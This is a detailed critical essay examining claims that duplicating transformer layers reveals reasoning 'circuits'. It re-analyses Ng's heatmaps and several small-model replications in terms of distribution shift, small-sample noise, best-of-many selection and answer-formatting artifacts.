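In the arithmetic heatmap, Ng reports gains from repeating blocks that start at almost any layer, provided they end before about layer 60. Scores fall if the block covers only the first few layers or reaches into the last 20. By this description, blocks with no layer in common, such as (15, 25) and (45, 55), both help. If arithmetic depended on one circuit that only works whole, most of these blocks should be useless or harmful, because they would miss the circuit or cut through it. The tolerance reading predicts a broad region of gains if every block brings a similar small benefit.

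The EQ map fits the circuit idea better. It is patchy, with strong gains for blocks that start near layer 45 and end near layer 55, and regions of poor performance on either side. Duplicating any of the last ten layers has almost no effect. If distribution shift lowered every test score by the same number of points, tolerance of that shift could not explain two such different maps from one model.

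The same distribution shift can lower scores more on one test than on another. A model writes a long number digit by digit, so a slight disturbance in the late layers may change a digit or end the number early, whereas moving an emotion rating from 60 to 65 lowers the score only a little. This could explain why the late layers matter for arithmetic and not for EQ. It does not explain the patches in the middle of the EQ map, which must come from either a task-specific benefit or chance.

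Luck can produce whole patches as well as isolated cells. Every configuration is tested on the same 16 scenarios, and neighbouring configurations are very similar models. If a second pass through layers 45 to 54 happens to fix the answer to one scenario, one through layers 45 to 55 will often fix it too. A smooth patch therefore shows that similar models behave similarly on those 16 scenarios. A different set of scenarios might produce patches elsewhere.

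#### Single layers and blocks of seven

Ng's circuit argument starts from an experiment he ran before settling on blocks, in which he repeated single middle layers several times each. Scores almost always fell, usually by a lot. He reasoned that if each middle layer made its own small improvement to the answer, repeating any one of them should help at least slightly. Since it didn't, he concluded that the layers must work like the steps of a recipe, where repeating one step achieves nothing but repeating the whole sequence gives the model a second attempt.

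Large losses from one extra run of one layer would count against the tolerance reading. But Ng repeated these layers n times and does not give n. Repeating one layer many times can shift the stream as far as repeating a block. If a layer's update is a tenth as long as the stream's original length and the layer adds it eight times, the total is eight tenths of that length, the same proportion as in the earlier worked example after a block's second pass.

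Duplicating a single layer could also fail without the layers forming a recipe. If each layer helps a little, one layer's benefit may be too small to detect on 16 questions, or slightly smaller than the damage from duplication. The dnhkng announcement describes single-layer duplication as doing nothing, which is closer to this possibility than to the large losses in the post.

The same announcement claims that only blocks of about seven layers work, and that longer ones make the model worse. The arithmetic map contradicts the first half, since it shows gains for blocks of many lengths. Even where there is a best length, it need not be the length of a circuit. Suppose that repeating n layers gives a benefit of n points, and that the damage grows with the square of the length:

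```
delta(n) = n − n²/14
```

Repeating one layer then gains 0.93 points, repeating seven gains 3.5, repeating 14 gains nothing and repeating 20 loses 8.6. The best length is exactly seven, although every layer in this invented model contributes equally and none depends on another. Damage that grows faster than the benefit is enough to produce a peak.

The recipe idea also predicts that the order of the steps matters. A reader who commented on the dnhkng announcement ran a repeated block backwards and found that it made little difference, but gave no figures. If that result held up, it would be hard to explain with the recipe idea but easy to explain if each layer mostly adds its own contribution to a shared stream. The same reader compared two ways of repeating layers in an 80-layer model. Repeating Ng's seven-layer block raised the overall score only from 0.539 to 0.545 and lowered the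 scores on reasoning and word problems, while running layers 48 to 53 three times in total raised the overall score to 0.774. The testing was informal, with questions partly written by an AI model.

#### Sharp edges in GLM-4.7

The most specific evidence for circuits comes from GLM-4.7, a 92-layer model from Zhipu AI. Ng describes a patch in its arithmetic map where the repeated block starts at layer 35. Scores don't improve until the block's end position j reaches 43, and some shorter blocks make them worse. Scores improve solidly with j from 43 to 46, but the gains collapse at 47. He concludes that a neighbouring circuit starts there, and that including even one of its steps spoils the result. The EQ map has no such patch.

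Sharp edges are harder to explain with the tolerance reading than a warm region in the middle is. One layer out of 92 usually changes the residual stream only slightly, so the states at the re-entry and exit points should be nearly the same for j = 46 and j = 47, and the damage should change gradually. A steep drop suggests that layer 46 does something unusual, though not necessarily that it belongs to another circuit.

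The architecture is another possible explanation. GLM-4.7 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each feed-forward sublayer contains many networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Because each expert is either picked or not, a small shift in the stream can make the router switch from one expert to another, so damage could rise abruptly even when the shift grows smoothly. Ng's first post does not mention this possibility and gives no scores or error estimates for the patch.

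The circuit account also has an internal problem. If a circuit starts at layer 35 and only works whole, it has one last layer, so only one value of j should be correct. Ng reports gains at four values, which means the repeated block can include or exclude layers 43, 44 and 45 without losing the gains. These layers cannot be essential steps of the circuit, because leaving them out does no harm, and they cannot belong to a neighbouring circuit that ruins the result when included, because including them does no harm either. The patch might still contain a functional unit, but the unit's boundary spans at least three layers.

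Ng also chatted with some of the configurations that performed badly. Some got stuck in loops, and one suddenly proposed acting like cowboys and then produced pages of laughter. He compares this to damage to specific brain regions, with one circuit doubled at the expense of another. But he also suggests that the stuttering models' decoding layers may have been pushed out of alignment, which would be an effect of distribution shift. We should expect strange and varied failures when different layers receive states they weren't trained to handle.

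### In Qwen3.5-27B, one layer is nearly enough

For the second post, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng ran the same two tests on Qwen3.5-27B. The best single block, (24, 35), repeated 11 layers and raised the arithmetic score by 0.1203 and the EQ score by 0.0900. The best block for EQ, (29, 34), repeated five layers and raised the EQ score by 0.0975. Both blocks are near the middle of the stack, as in Qwen2-72B.

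He then returned to single layers, repeating each of the 64 layers between two and eight times, and this time some of them helped. Running layer 10 three times raised the arithmetic score by 0.0774, with almost no change in EQ. With 16 questions, that gain equals one and a quarter questions going from zero to full marks, so it may not mean much. The largest gain from any block was 0.1203, or about two questions, so it deserves the same caution.

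The arithmetic test was also close to its ceiling. Ng gives the unmodified model's score in the single-layer experiment as 0.8763, so it could gain at most 0.1237. If the full sweep used the same baseline, (24, 35) brought the model to 0.9966. Near a ceiling, configurations with different benefits get similar scores, and the map looks broad and uniform. The ceiling also limits what Ng can learn from combining blocks. His best combination of four blocks raised arithmetic by 0.1122, less than (24, 35) alone. He took the modest total gains as a sign that circuits interfere with each other, but the arithmetic score, at least, had little room to rise further.

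#### The larger tests

To check his best candidates, Ng built larger tests with 120 arithmetic questions and 139 EQ scenarios. He measured 397 configurations on them, drawn from the full sweep, the single-layer repeats and two searches over combinations. He then looked for configurations that no smaller one could match. Only four remained:

| Configuration | Layers repeated | Arithmetic delta | EQ delta | Sum |
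|---|---|---|---|---|
| (33, 34) | 1 | +0.0179 | +0.0945 | +0.1124 |
| (31, 34) | 3 | +0.0207 | +0.0972 | +0.1179 |
| (30, 35) | 5 | +0.0279 | +0.0979 | +0.1257 |
| (26, 34) | 8 | +0.0279 | +0.1009 | +0.1288 |

The configuration with the highest score always belongs on such a list, whatever its size. So none of the 397 had a sum above 0.1288 on the larger tests, although (24, 35) had reached 0.2104 on the small ones. Some of that drop may come from harder or different questions, and some from selecting the highest of thousands of noisy scores, a problem that other replications show more clearly.

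The first row is difficult for the circuit argument because repeating layer 33 alone gives 94% of the EQ gain of the eight-layer block. In the first post, Ng had argued for circuits by comparing a single layer to one step of a recipe, which is useless to repeat by itself. He classifies (33, 34) as a contiguous block, and jokingly admits that "just saying it's a block makes the story nicer, ok?"

Ng nevertheless says the table is what the circuit hypothesis predicts, with a core unit around layers 30 to 34 and some useful context around it. But the best configuration, (26, 34), stops at layer 33 and leaves out the unit's last layer. The configuration (31, 34) leaves out both the first and the last, and still gets more than 90% of the best combined score. The repeated block can leave out the unit's end layers and include neighbouring ones with only small changes in the result, which is the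 opposite of what he inferred from GLM-4.7.

The hypothesis would predict little about a heatmap if it allowed circuits of one, five or eleven layers, with sharp or soft edges. Allowing single-layer circuits could explain the result for layer 33, which would then be a complete circuit, with the surrounding layers adding a little. But it would also mean abandoning the original argument, which depended on single-layer repeats failing.

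#### Why did the EQ scores change so much?

The small and large EQ tests give very different results for repeating a single layer. On the 16 scenarios, the best repeat of any single layer raised the score by only 0.0131. That sweep included running layer 33 twice, which therefore gained at most 0.0131. On the 139 scenarios, the same repeat gained 0.0945, more than seven times as much. Ng does not discuss the difference in the post.

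On the small test, the results look as we would expect from the first post, with 0.0975 for a block of five layers and almost nothing for any single layer. That contrast disappears on the large test. If the 16 scenarios were unrepresentative, every EQ heatmap in the series becomes much less informative about where the useful layers are, because they all rely on so few questions.

Alternatively, the original model may have done unusually badly on the larger EQ test, for a reason that almost any modification removes. The four EQ deltas in the table lie between 0.0945 and 0.1009, although the number of repeated layers ranges from one to eight. That would make sense if all four included a common gain of about 0.09. Perhaps the original model answers some scenarios in a format that the scoring program rejects, and a slight disturbance to the stream is enough to change the format. Ng reports no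 baseline score for the larger tests, so this remains an open question. Adding noise of a similar size at layer 33 would help to answer it, since noise should also raise the score by about 0.09 if any disturbance is enough.

The arithmetic gains on the larger test are less puzzling and much smaller. They rise from 0.0179 for one layer to 0.0279 for eight, a difference of about 1.2 correct answers on 120 questions. Longer blocks may help, but the difference is too small to locate a circuit.

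If a second pass through a good block carries the reasoning one step further, a third might take it further still. In a forum discussion of *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng reported that repeating the same block multiple times in his search did not help, "somewhat surprisingly". This is less surprising under the tolerance reading, because each extra pass moves the stream further from what the later layers were trained on. The circuit account can also explain it if the second pass has already done all that the circuit can do. In the informal Hacker News test, however, the largest gain came from a block that ran three times.

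### Do the middle layers share a language?

Heatmaps show only the effect of repeating layers, so Ng also looked in the hidden states for the three phases of translation, reasoning and translation back. He credits the idea to a reader, Evan Maunder, who had run one sentence through a model in English, Mandarin and Base64 and compared the hidden states at each layer. Ng did the same on Qwen3.5-27B with a fact about photosynthesis and a line of poetry, each in English and Chinese. At each layer, he averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each text and computed the cosine similarity between texts.

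In the middle of the stack, texts with the same content in different languages had an average similarity of 0.920, compared with 0.882 for texts in the same language with different content. Ng took this as direct evidence that the model reasons in a language-independent space from roughly layer 10 to layer 50.

In his third post, *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?*, Ng (2026) extended the comparison to eight languages and eight topics, for a total of 64 sentences and 2,016 pairs. He found the same broad pattern in all four models he tested, including GLM-4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. A Hindi sentence about photosynthesis was closer to a Japanese one on the same topic than to a Hindi one about cooking. In a further test with English, Python code and LaTeX formulas, content overtook format only slightly, between about layers 27 and 33.

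That meaning becomes more important than language in the middle layers is plausible, and the agreement between four differently built models is good evidence for it. Some of the finer details come from the method, though. Ng subtracts the average of the texts at each layer before comparing them, so the vectors at each layer add up to zero. For n vectors of equal length that add up to zero, the average cosine over all pairs is fixed:

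```
average cosine = −1 / (n − 1)
```

With four texts, the average similarity across the six pairs must be −1/3, so if the two same-content pairs are very similar, the other four must have strongly negative similarities. Ng interprets these negative values as a sign that the model actively separates content from language, but the subtraction would produce them anyway.

With 64 sentences this effect almost disappears, because the average similarity after centering must be only about −0.016. However, the third post lists average similarities "after centering" of 0.902 for the same content in different languages, 0.891 for different content in the same language, and 0.829 for pairs that share neither. Weighted by the number of pairs, these average 0.84, so they must be the raw values unless a few sentences have enormously larger vectors than the rest. The advantage of content over language,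 averaged over all layers, is then 0.011.

### Why a match would make looping safe but not useful

In *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?*, Ng connects the scans to duplication by arguing that a layer's input matches its output in the language-independent layers, which lets the model "think again" through the same circuit. He argues that early and late layers work on a specific format and that looping through them breaks the model.

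A match can explain why looping does little damage, but not why it helps. To explain a gain, Ng still has to show that the second pass computes something useful. Describing that pass as "think again" assumes that it does.

The scans also measure the wrong similarity for his purpose. They compare different sentences only within the same layer, but a re-entry point requires comparing the same sentence's states at two different layers, to see whether layer 24, for example, can use the state that normally enters layer 35.

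Translations can be highly similar to each other at both layers even if the states at one layer don't match those at the other. If every state at layer 35 were the corresponding state at layer 24 turned through the same rotation, the similarities between sentences would be identical at the two layers, and the scan would show the same organisation by meaning at both. But layer 24 might be unable to use the rotated states, because its weights respond to particular directions. Residual connections make a complete rotation unlikely, since each layer only adds to the stream it receives. For the same reason, we should expect a match in any part of the stack where the updates are small, whether or not the layers there work independently of language.

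Subtracting each layer's average makes the scans even less suitable, because it removes part of what a layer receives at a re-entry point. In Phi-2, that average keeps most feed-forward units off. *Similarity of neural networks representations* (2026) warns, however, that without this subtraction, an offset tied to depth contaminates every comparison between layers.

Ng's results for late layers also fit his explanation badly. If these layers translate into specific words and cannot process their own output, repeating them should break the model on every task. Ng states in the third post that duplicating late layers does break it. But in the first post's EQ map, duplicating any of the last ten layers of Qwen2-72B had almost no effect. Updates that are small relative to the norm of the residual stream would explain this better than a translation into words would.

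### Did the scan predict the heatmap?

*LLM Neuroanatomy II* claims that the reasoning region in the scan corresponds almost perfectly to the region where duplication helps, and that the anatomy predicts the heatmaps. The third post says they are exactly the same layers. Neither post calculates a correlation between the scan and the duplication results. The second post reports rank correlations of up to 0.944, but they come from a statistical model that Ng trained on thousands of measured configurations to predict the scores of others. That model's inputs described which layers were repeated and how often, and did not include the similarity scan.

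Correlating the scan with the heatmap would first require a rule for converting one into the other, because the scan has one set of values per layer and the heatmap has one value for every pair (i, j). The obvious rule is that a block should help if it lies entirely inside the reasoning region. In the second post, that region runs from about layer 10 to layer 50 of Qwen3.5-27B, so the rule selects roughly two-fifths of the 2,080 configurations. In the third post, which uses more sentences on the same model, the region ends near layer 45 and the rule selects about a third. All of Ng's best single blocks lie inside both versions of the region, but so would almost any peak near the middle of the stack.

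The rule also cannot explain the features that led Ng to propose circuits. It does not show why (24, 35) is better than (12, 23), or why gains in GLM-4.7 end at j = 46. It predicts the same map for every task, because the scan does not depend on whether the task involves arithmetic or emotions. At best it accounts for the map's broad outline, which tolerance already explains.

Ng had already published heatmaps of Qwen2-72B and GLM-4.7 before he ran any scan, and he presented the scan together with the heatmaps of Qwen3.5-27B. He set the boundaries of the three phases by eye. By his account, he expected repeats to work best in the middle of the stack before he ran the Qwen2-72B sweep, and he was broadly right. But he based that expectation on Base64 and on Goliath, which mainly showed that a network can survive having its layers rearranged.

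Ng could have run a fair test on MiniMax M2.5, a 62-layer model. The third post includes a scan of it, and its duplication sweep was still running when he published the second post. He could have used the scan to predict which blocks would help when duplicated and which would not, then checked the predictions against the finished heatmap. To test the tolerance reading at the same time, he could have made a second set of predictions from the similarity between each block's input and output, without using any translations.

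## Devstral-24B, small-model replications and the problem of picking the best block

Other people soon tried layer duplication on smaller models, and one of them reported a much larger gain than any of Ng's. In the Hacker News post *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training*, xlayn (2026) repeated layers 12 to 14, or configuration (12, 15), of Devstral-24B, a coding model from the French company Mistral. The model's score on a logical deduction test more than tripled. The page for xlayn's accompanying software, *LLM Circuit Finder*, calls such blocks "indivisible cognitive units".

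The gain is too large to be luck, but the original model's score was suspiciously low, so it is unclear whether the second pass improved the model's reasoning or only how it wrote its answers.

### Fifty questions per test

xlayn ran both versions of the model on the first 50 questions of each benchmark. The post gives these scores:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Original | Modified | Extra correct answers |
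|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard, logical deduction | Working out the order of objects from clues | 0.22 | 0.76 | 27 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths problems | 0.48 | 0.64 | 8 |
| MBPP | Short Python programs | 0.72 | 0.78 | 3 |

Each test has 50 questions, so the standard error of each difference is roughly 0.08 to 0.10 if we treat the two runs as separate samples. The logical deduction gain is more than six standard errors, the GSM8K gain is less than two, and the MBPP gain is less than one.

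xlayn's original post claimed that nothing had degraded. About a day later, after running the full tests, xlayn reported a much better GSM8K result but small losses in the other categories. A third-party summary of *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM* lists instruction following and code generation among the losses. MBPP tests code generation, so the gain of three questions apparently became a loss.

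### A baseline no better than guessing

BIG-Bench Hard has versions of the logical deduction test with three, five and seven objects. Each question has as many answer options as objects, so guessing scores about 0.33, 0.20 or 0.14. The command xlayn posted specifies the five-object version. Guessing there would get about 10 of the 50 questions right, and the original Devstral got 11.

Devstral seems unlikely to have been guessing, since the prompts contained worked examples with step-by-step reasoning and the same model solved 36 of 50 programming problems. It seems more likely that the original model often found the right answer but wrote it in a form that the scoring program did not accept. Such formats can be strict. For example, the BIG-Bench Hard prompt in EvalScope, a different testing tool, asks for the exact phrase "So the answer is", followed by the answer, without quotation marks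 or markdown. A model that habitually puts its answers in bold could lose marks under rules like these.

If so, the match with chance is a coincidence. Suppose both versions solve 80% of the puzzles, but the program can read only 27.5% of the original model's answers and 95% of the modified model's:

```
original:  0.80 × 0.275 = 0.22
modified:  0.80 × 0.95  = 0.76
```

In this invented case, the second pass improves the formatting but does not change the reasoning. The GSM8K result may also reflect formatting, because strict scoring accepts only answers in a set form and 0.48 is low for a model of this size on grade-school maths.

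Faulty software could also lower the baseline. Unsloth's guide to running the model, *Devstral 2* (2025), announced in December that Unsloth had fixed problems in the model's chat template, the markup that separates a user's messages from the model's. Unsloth expected the fixes to improve results significantly. There is no evidence that xlayn used a faulty copy. Reading the original model's 39 wrong answers would show whether it failed at logic or at formatting.

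The way xlayn chose the block makes a formatting gain more likely. Choosing by arithmetic and EQ scores had not produced a better model, so xlayn added a reasoning test made from a few of the benchmark problems, then picked the best of about ten quick runs. If the original model was losing marks for formatting, this search would favour any block that fixed the formatting. Ng's leaderboard result does not have this problem because he chose his block using unrelated tasks.

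### Does duplication disable something harmful?

In the same thread, a user called 4bpp argued that duplicating layers can only break things, and that it raises a score when it happens to break something harmful. On this account, the model still works because the repeated layers change most inputs very little. 4bpp's explanation for the higher score is that training has made the model worse at reasoning, perhaps through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers. The repeated layers would be involved in that harm, and running them twice would disrupt it.

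Another user objected that developers were unlikely to tolerate training that damaged reasoning. 4bpp replied that people rate answers higher when the answers agree with them, so a model might also learn to affirm its own mistakes. 4bpp also pointed out that this kind of training had made GPT-4 worse at judging how likely its answers were to be right, which is a real drawback but not the same as reasoning poorly.

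The suppression explanation can hold even if the model's reasoning is intact. A habit that makes the scoring program miss correct answers would be enough, such as putting them in bold when the program expects plain text. This version fits the Devstral baseline well.

The argument is weak where it claims that running the layers twice would disrupt the harm. If a layer suppresses the right answer by adding a vector to the residual stream, a second pass should normally add more of that vector and suppress the answer further. Duplication would help only if the second pass reversed the first, or if it distorted the stream so much that later layers stopped responding to the vector.

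4bpp proposed deleting the same layers as a test. If the layers refine the answer, the score should fall, and if they suppress it, the score should rise about as much as it does under duplication. A rise would be strong evidence for suppression, but a fall would be weaker evidence against it, because the same layers might both suppress some answers and do work the model needs. Nobody in the thread reported trying this on Devstral.

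A third user, ACCount37, preferred a more conventional explanation, in which middle layers gradually refine a shared representation and some tasks need more refinement than the model's layers provide. ACCount37 still expected duplication to cause losses on other tasks, so the losses in xlayn's later run do not show which of the two explanations is right.

### Circuits that depend on one question

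xlayn also posted part of a sweep of Phi-4, a 40-layer model from Microsoft, covering 38 blocks of three to six layers. The reasoning scores move in steps of 5.88 points, which means that the test had 17 questions. The original model got 16 right, and every modified model got between 14 and 17.

xlayn ranked the blocks by a combined score that adds the changes in EQ and reasoning. The largest EQ change in the sweep is 2.23 points, so a single reasoning question outweighs anything that happens on the EQ test. These are the four blocks that start at layer 6:

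| Configuration | Reasoning questions right | Arithmetic delta | EQ delta (points) | Combined delta (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 9) | 16 of 17 | +0.0401 | +1.21 | +1.21 |
| (6, 10) | 15 of 17 | +0.0720 | +1.88 | −4.01 |
| (6, 11) | 17 of 17 | +0.0762 | +1.13 | +7.02 |
| (6, 12) | 16 of 17 | +0.0287 | +0.90 | +0.90 |

The combined score rises by 11 points when the block grows from four layers to five, and drops by 6 when it grows to six. The rise comes from two questions, so it is weak evidence for the sharp boundary that xlayn describes, where a shift of one layer makes the effect disappear or reverse. Arithmetic hardly changes between (6, 10) and (6, 11), and EQ falls slightly.

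*CircuitProbe* uses xlayn's Phi-4 sweep as its ground truth, with (6, 11) as the model's primary reasoning circuit. Repeating that circuit adds one correct answer on the reasoning test, as does repeating the secondary circuit the paper reports near the end of the stack. The arithmetic results are more convincing and do seem to follow a pattern. All 22 blocks that start at layer 18 or later lower the arithmetic score, while 12 of the 16 that start earlier raise it. However, the best arithmetic block covers layers 6 to 10, much earlier in the stack than Ng's best blocks.

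The other replications used similarly small tests. xlayn reported that repeating layers 7 to 9 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B raised its reasoning score from 76% to 94%, which matches 13 and 16 correct answers out of 17. *CircuitProbe* reports that the best of 12 configurations, (2, 5), raised Mistral-7B's score from 29.4% to 70.6%, which would be seven more correct answers on a 17-question test.

The Mistral gain did not hold on a larger test of 250 questions, where duplicating a circuit lowered the model's score from 52.8% to 47.2%, a loss of 14 correct answers. *CircuitProbe* suggests that duplication strengthens particular reasoning skills while disrupting broader ones, such as instruction following and formatting. But the 250 questions were maths and reasoning problems, including 50 from five-object logical deduction. Luck on the smaller test would explain the difference at least as well.

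*CircuitProbe* also concludes from this larger test that duplication helps models of up to about 3 billion parameters and harms those with 7 billion or more, but it tested only six models. The results range from a loss of 14 questions to a gain of 25, and one of the gains is a single question. Without duplication, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 60.0%, while the larger Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.2% and 50.4%. The larger models are unlikely to be worse at reasoning, so formatting or answer length probably affected their scores. The 3B model also had the largest gain in the Qwen family, 4.8 points, and some of that gain may come from recovering marks lost to these problems.

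### The 4B sweep

The most complete replication is the blog post *One Layer, +12%*, from Austin's Nerdy Things, which tests all 667 configurations of the 36-layer Qwen3-4B, including the unmodified model. It uses Ng's 16 arithmetic questions and 16 EQ scenarios. The unmodified model scored 0.305 on arithmetic and 0.749 on EQ, which left plenty of room for improvement, unlike in Ng's Qwen3.5-27B sweep.

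The arithmetic map shows gains across a broad band from the middle of the stack into the upper layers, while gains on the EQ map are concentrated around layers 7 to 16. Repeating layers in the range 21 to 27 improves arithmetic and leaves EQ about the same. The blogger concludes that emotional processing happens slightly earlier than mathematical processing.

Ng's maps do not support this as a general rule. The EQ gains in Qwen3-4B lie between about 19% and 44% of the model's depth. The best EQ block in Qwen3.5-27B lies at about 45% to 53%, and the strongest EQ region in Qwen2-72B, where arithmetic also improved, at about 56% to 69%. Emotional processing might be in a different place in each model, but with only 16 EQ scenarios, chance could also have moved the peak.

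Both maps show the same cold regions, where repeating early or late layers ruins both scores. Part of this agreement may come from the method, because the scanner saved time by no longer testing a configuration if its first two arithmetic answers were garbage. A configuration that failed this check never got a proper EQ test, so its arithmetic result may have determined its score on both maps.

Some of the best configurations don't fit the three-phase picture of encoding, reasoning and decoding. Austin's Nerdy Things describes layers 0 to 6 as an encoding wall, yet repeating layer 2 or layer 5 alone raised the combined score. Repeating layer 3 badly damaged the model, but one unusual layer would explain that better than a boundary between phases. The highest combined score came from (14, 36), which repeats layer 14 through the end of the stack, including the late layers that supposedly produce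 garbage when repeated.

#### Fourteen single layers out of 35

Fourteen of the 35 single-layer repeats beat the original model, which surprised the blogger most, but we would expect 17 or 18 to beat it by chance if repeating a layer made no real difference. The size of the gains is better evidence than their number. The best repeat, of layer 21, raised the combined score by 0.126, or about two full questions out of 32. Several nearby layers also helped, which is a little more than we would expect if the gains were scattered by chance.

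Repeating layer 21 of Qwen3-4B gave about 85% of the best gain in its sweep. Austin's Nerdy Things contrasts this with Ng's 27B model, where single layers supposedly do very little, and infers that layers in small models are less specialised. But the 1.5% it lists as the gain from repeating layer 33 of the larger model is the increase in the model's size, according to *LLM Neuroanatomy II*. The gain was 0.1124, or 87% of the best combined score on Ng's larger tests, so the two models look similar on this measure.

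### The best of 2,000 useless changes

Picking the highest score from a sweep exaggerates the benefit, even if every individual measurement is fair. Suppose duplication does nothing, and each delta is a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.03. On a 16-question test, that is about half a question. The more configurations someone tries, the better the luckiest one looks:

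| Independent configurations | Expected best result, in standard deviations | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 2.7 | 0.08 |
| 667 | 3.1 | 0.09 |
| 2,000 | 3.4 | 0.10 |

Ng's sweep of Qwen3.5-27B tested 2,080 configurations. The best gains were about 0.10 for EQ and 0.12 for arithmetic, but with so many configurations, luck alone could produce gains of roughly this size.

This calculation is only illustrative. The 0.03 is an assumption, and many real configurations damage the model too much to have any chance of scoring highest. Neighbouring configurations also have correlated scores because they repeat nearly the same layers. This reduces the effective number of independent configurations, but the expected maximum falls slowly as that number shrinks. If 2,000 configurations behaved like 200 independent ones, the apparent gain would still be 0.08.

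This noise comes from the choice of questions, since another 16 would give every configuration a different score. Running the same test again does not remove it. The model always chose the most likely next token, so it gave identical answers in all five runs that Austin's Nerdy Things checked.

### Why a lucky map can look smooth

A heatmap can be smooth even when the gains are due to luck, because neighbouring models tend to get the same questions right and so have similar lucky gains. The same applies to the patches in Ng's EQ map of Qwen2-72B.

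All the cells also share one baseline. If the original model narrowly misses two of the 16 questions, perhaps by dropping a final digit, and almost any slight disturbance fixes both, then mildly disturbed models gain 2/16, or 0.125. Severely disturbed models lose points on the other 14 questions. The heatmap would then have a smooth warm region surrounded by cold edges, even though no second pass had done any useful reasoning. The warm region would mark where duplication disturbs the model only slightly, as the tolerance reading predicts.

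With different questions, the original model might have narrowly passed those two instead, and the same region would be cold.

### What survives a re-test

Ng has good replies to the charge that he picked lucky blocks. The best is that repeating his chosen block in Qwen2-72B raised the model's leaderboard average on benchmarks he had not used to choose it, which should not happen if the block had won by luck.

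He also re-tested 397 configurations on the larger tests in *LLM Neuroanatomy II*. The 120 arithmetic questions were more varied than the original 16, with 60 square roots, 30 cube roots and 30 multiplications. If the noise was 0.03 with 16 questions, it should be about 0.011 with 120. The luckiest of 397 useless configurations would then gain about 0.03 by chance.

By that standard, the arithmetic gains are doubtful. The four configurations on Ng's final list gained between 0.018 and 0.028, compared with 0.12 for the best block in the original sweep. The EQ gains of 0.09 to 0.10 are about three times what luck would produce, so selection does not explain them. They could still come from better formatting, as with Devstral.

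Ng's remaining reply is that a statistical model can predict the scores. He trained it on 4,411 measured configurations and tested it on 232 others. The Spearman correlation between the predicted and measured rankings, where 1 is an exact match, was 0.933 for the combined score and 0.788 for arithmetic. If each configuration's score were independent noise, no model could rank unseen configurations this well.

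But those 232 configurations had answered the same 16 arithmetic questions and 16 EQ scenarios as the others. If blocks near layer 30 happen to do well on these questions, a predictive model can learn that pattern without learning whether they would do well on others. A high correlation over the whole range can also come largely from separating broken models from working ones, which is easier than finding the best block. When Ng used the predictive model to rank two million candidates, its top choice had a measured gain of 0.1152, about half that of the best block from the ordinary sweep. His size filter may have removed stronger but longer candidates.

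A better check would compare rankings across different questions. Ng has scores for the 397 re-tested configurations on both the small and the large tests, so he could correlate the two. These configurations are mostly strong, so broken models could not inflate the correlation. If the configurations that did best on the small tests also tended to do best on the large ones, we could trust the fine detail of the heatmaps much more.

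## Looping in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, with a correction for shift and a noise control

*Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, by Jonathan Lys and colleagues, starts from the finding that plain repetition does harm, whereas Ng's work started from signs that repeated layers can help. Lys and colleagues attribute the harm to distribution shift and try to reduce the shift by mixing the looped state with the ordinary one. They test the corrected loops on Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3 8B, and compare them with random noise of the same size. The corrected loops gain very little, and the correction also weakens the looping itself.

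### Plain repetition failed everywhere in Gemma 2 2B

The first experiment was a sweep of Gemma 2 2B with no correction, tested on WinoGrande, in which a model decides which of two candidates an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The loop count was 3, which in the paper means that each block ran three times in total, instead of twice as in an ordinary duplication sweep. Every configuration scored below the original model's 68.75%, and some came close to 50%, the score for guessing.

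No configuration beat the baseline. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so a full sweep has 351 configurations. If many of these loops had been harmless, a few should have beaten the baseline by chance. Three passes must therefore do real damage almost everywhere in this model, including the middle layers.

Lys and colleagues interpret the losses as evidence of distribution shift, but they measured only accuracy. They did not compare the streams that layers receive in a looped run with those in an ordinary run. The same losses could occur if later passes overwrote information the answer depends on. Repetition itself would then reduce accuracy, even if every layer could read its input perfectly. Shift is the more natural explanation for a loss at every depth, but this sweep can't separate the two explanations.

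### Three ways to hold the loop back

Write h₀ for the stream that leaves the block in the ordinary model, and G for one complete run through the block. In the earlier notation, G(x) = x + F(x). Each extra pass starts from a mixture m of the states so far:

```
h_t = G(m_(t-1)),   with m_0 = h_0
m_t = a_0·h_0 + a_1·h_1 + ... + a_t·h_t,   where the weights add up to 1
```

After the last pass, the mixture goes on to layer j. Plain looping gives all the weight to the newest state. The three corrections choose the weights differently:

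```
uniform averaging:  m_t = (h_0 + h_1 + ... + h_t) / (t + 1)
moving average:     m_t = η·h_0 + (1 − η)·h_t
auto-alignment:     weights = softmax(h_0·h_0, h_0·h_1, ..., h_0·h_t)
```

With one extra pass, h₁ is h₀ + F(h₀), so uniform averaging gives

```
m_1 = ½·h_0 + ½·(h_0 + F(h_0)) = h_0 + ½·F(h_0)
```

Averaging is equivalent to ordinary duplication with the second update halved. This keeps the state closer to those layer j received in training, but halving a harmful update would usually reduce the harm whatever its cause. So an improvement from averaging does not show that shift caused the harm.

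The gap widens with more passes. If every pass adds the same update, uniform averaging displaces the stream by 1/2 of that update after one extra pass, 1/2 + 1/3 after two, and 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 after three. At a loop count of 3 (two extra passes), uniform averaging displaces the stream by 0.83 of an update, while plain looping displaces it by 2.

The moving average keeps a fraction 1 − η of the displacement, so with η = ½ and one extra pass it equals uniform averaging. The paper does not report η or the loop count for its main results, so the strength of the intervention is unknown.

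Unless the software scales down its dot-product scores, auto-alignment behaves more like a switch, accepting an update that points along the stream and discarding one that points against it. After one extra pass, the weight on the new state depends only on the dot product of h₀ and F(h₀). In the earlier worked example, a second pass that repeats the first update has a dot product of 16 with the stream, so softmax gives the new state practically all the weight. If the second pass reversed the first update, the dot product would be −16 and the new state would get practically none.

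### What the corrected loops gained

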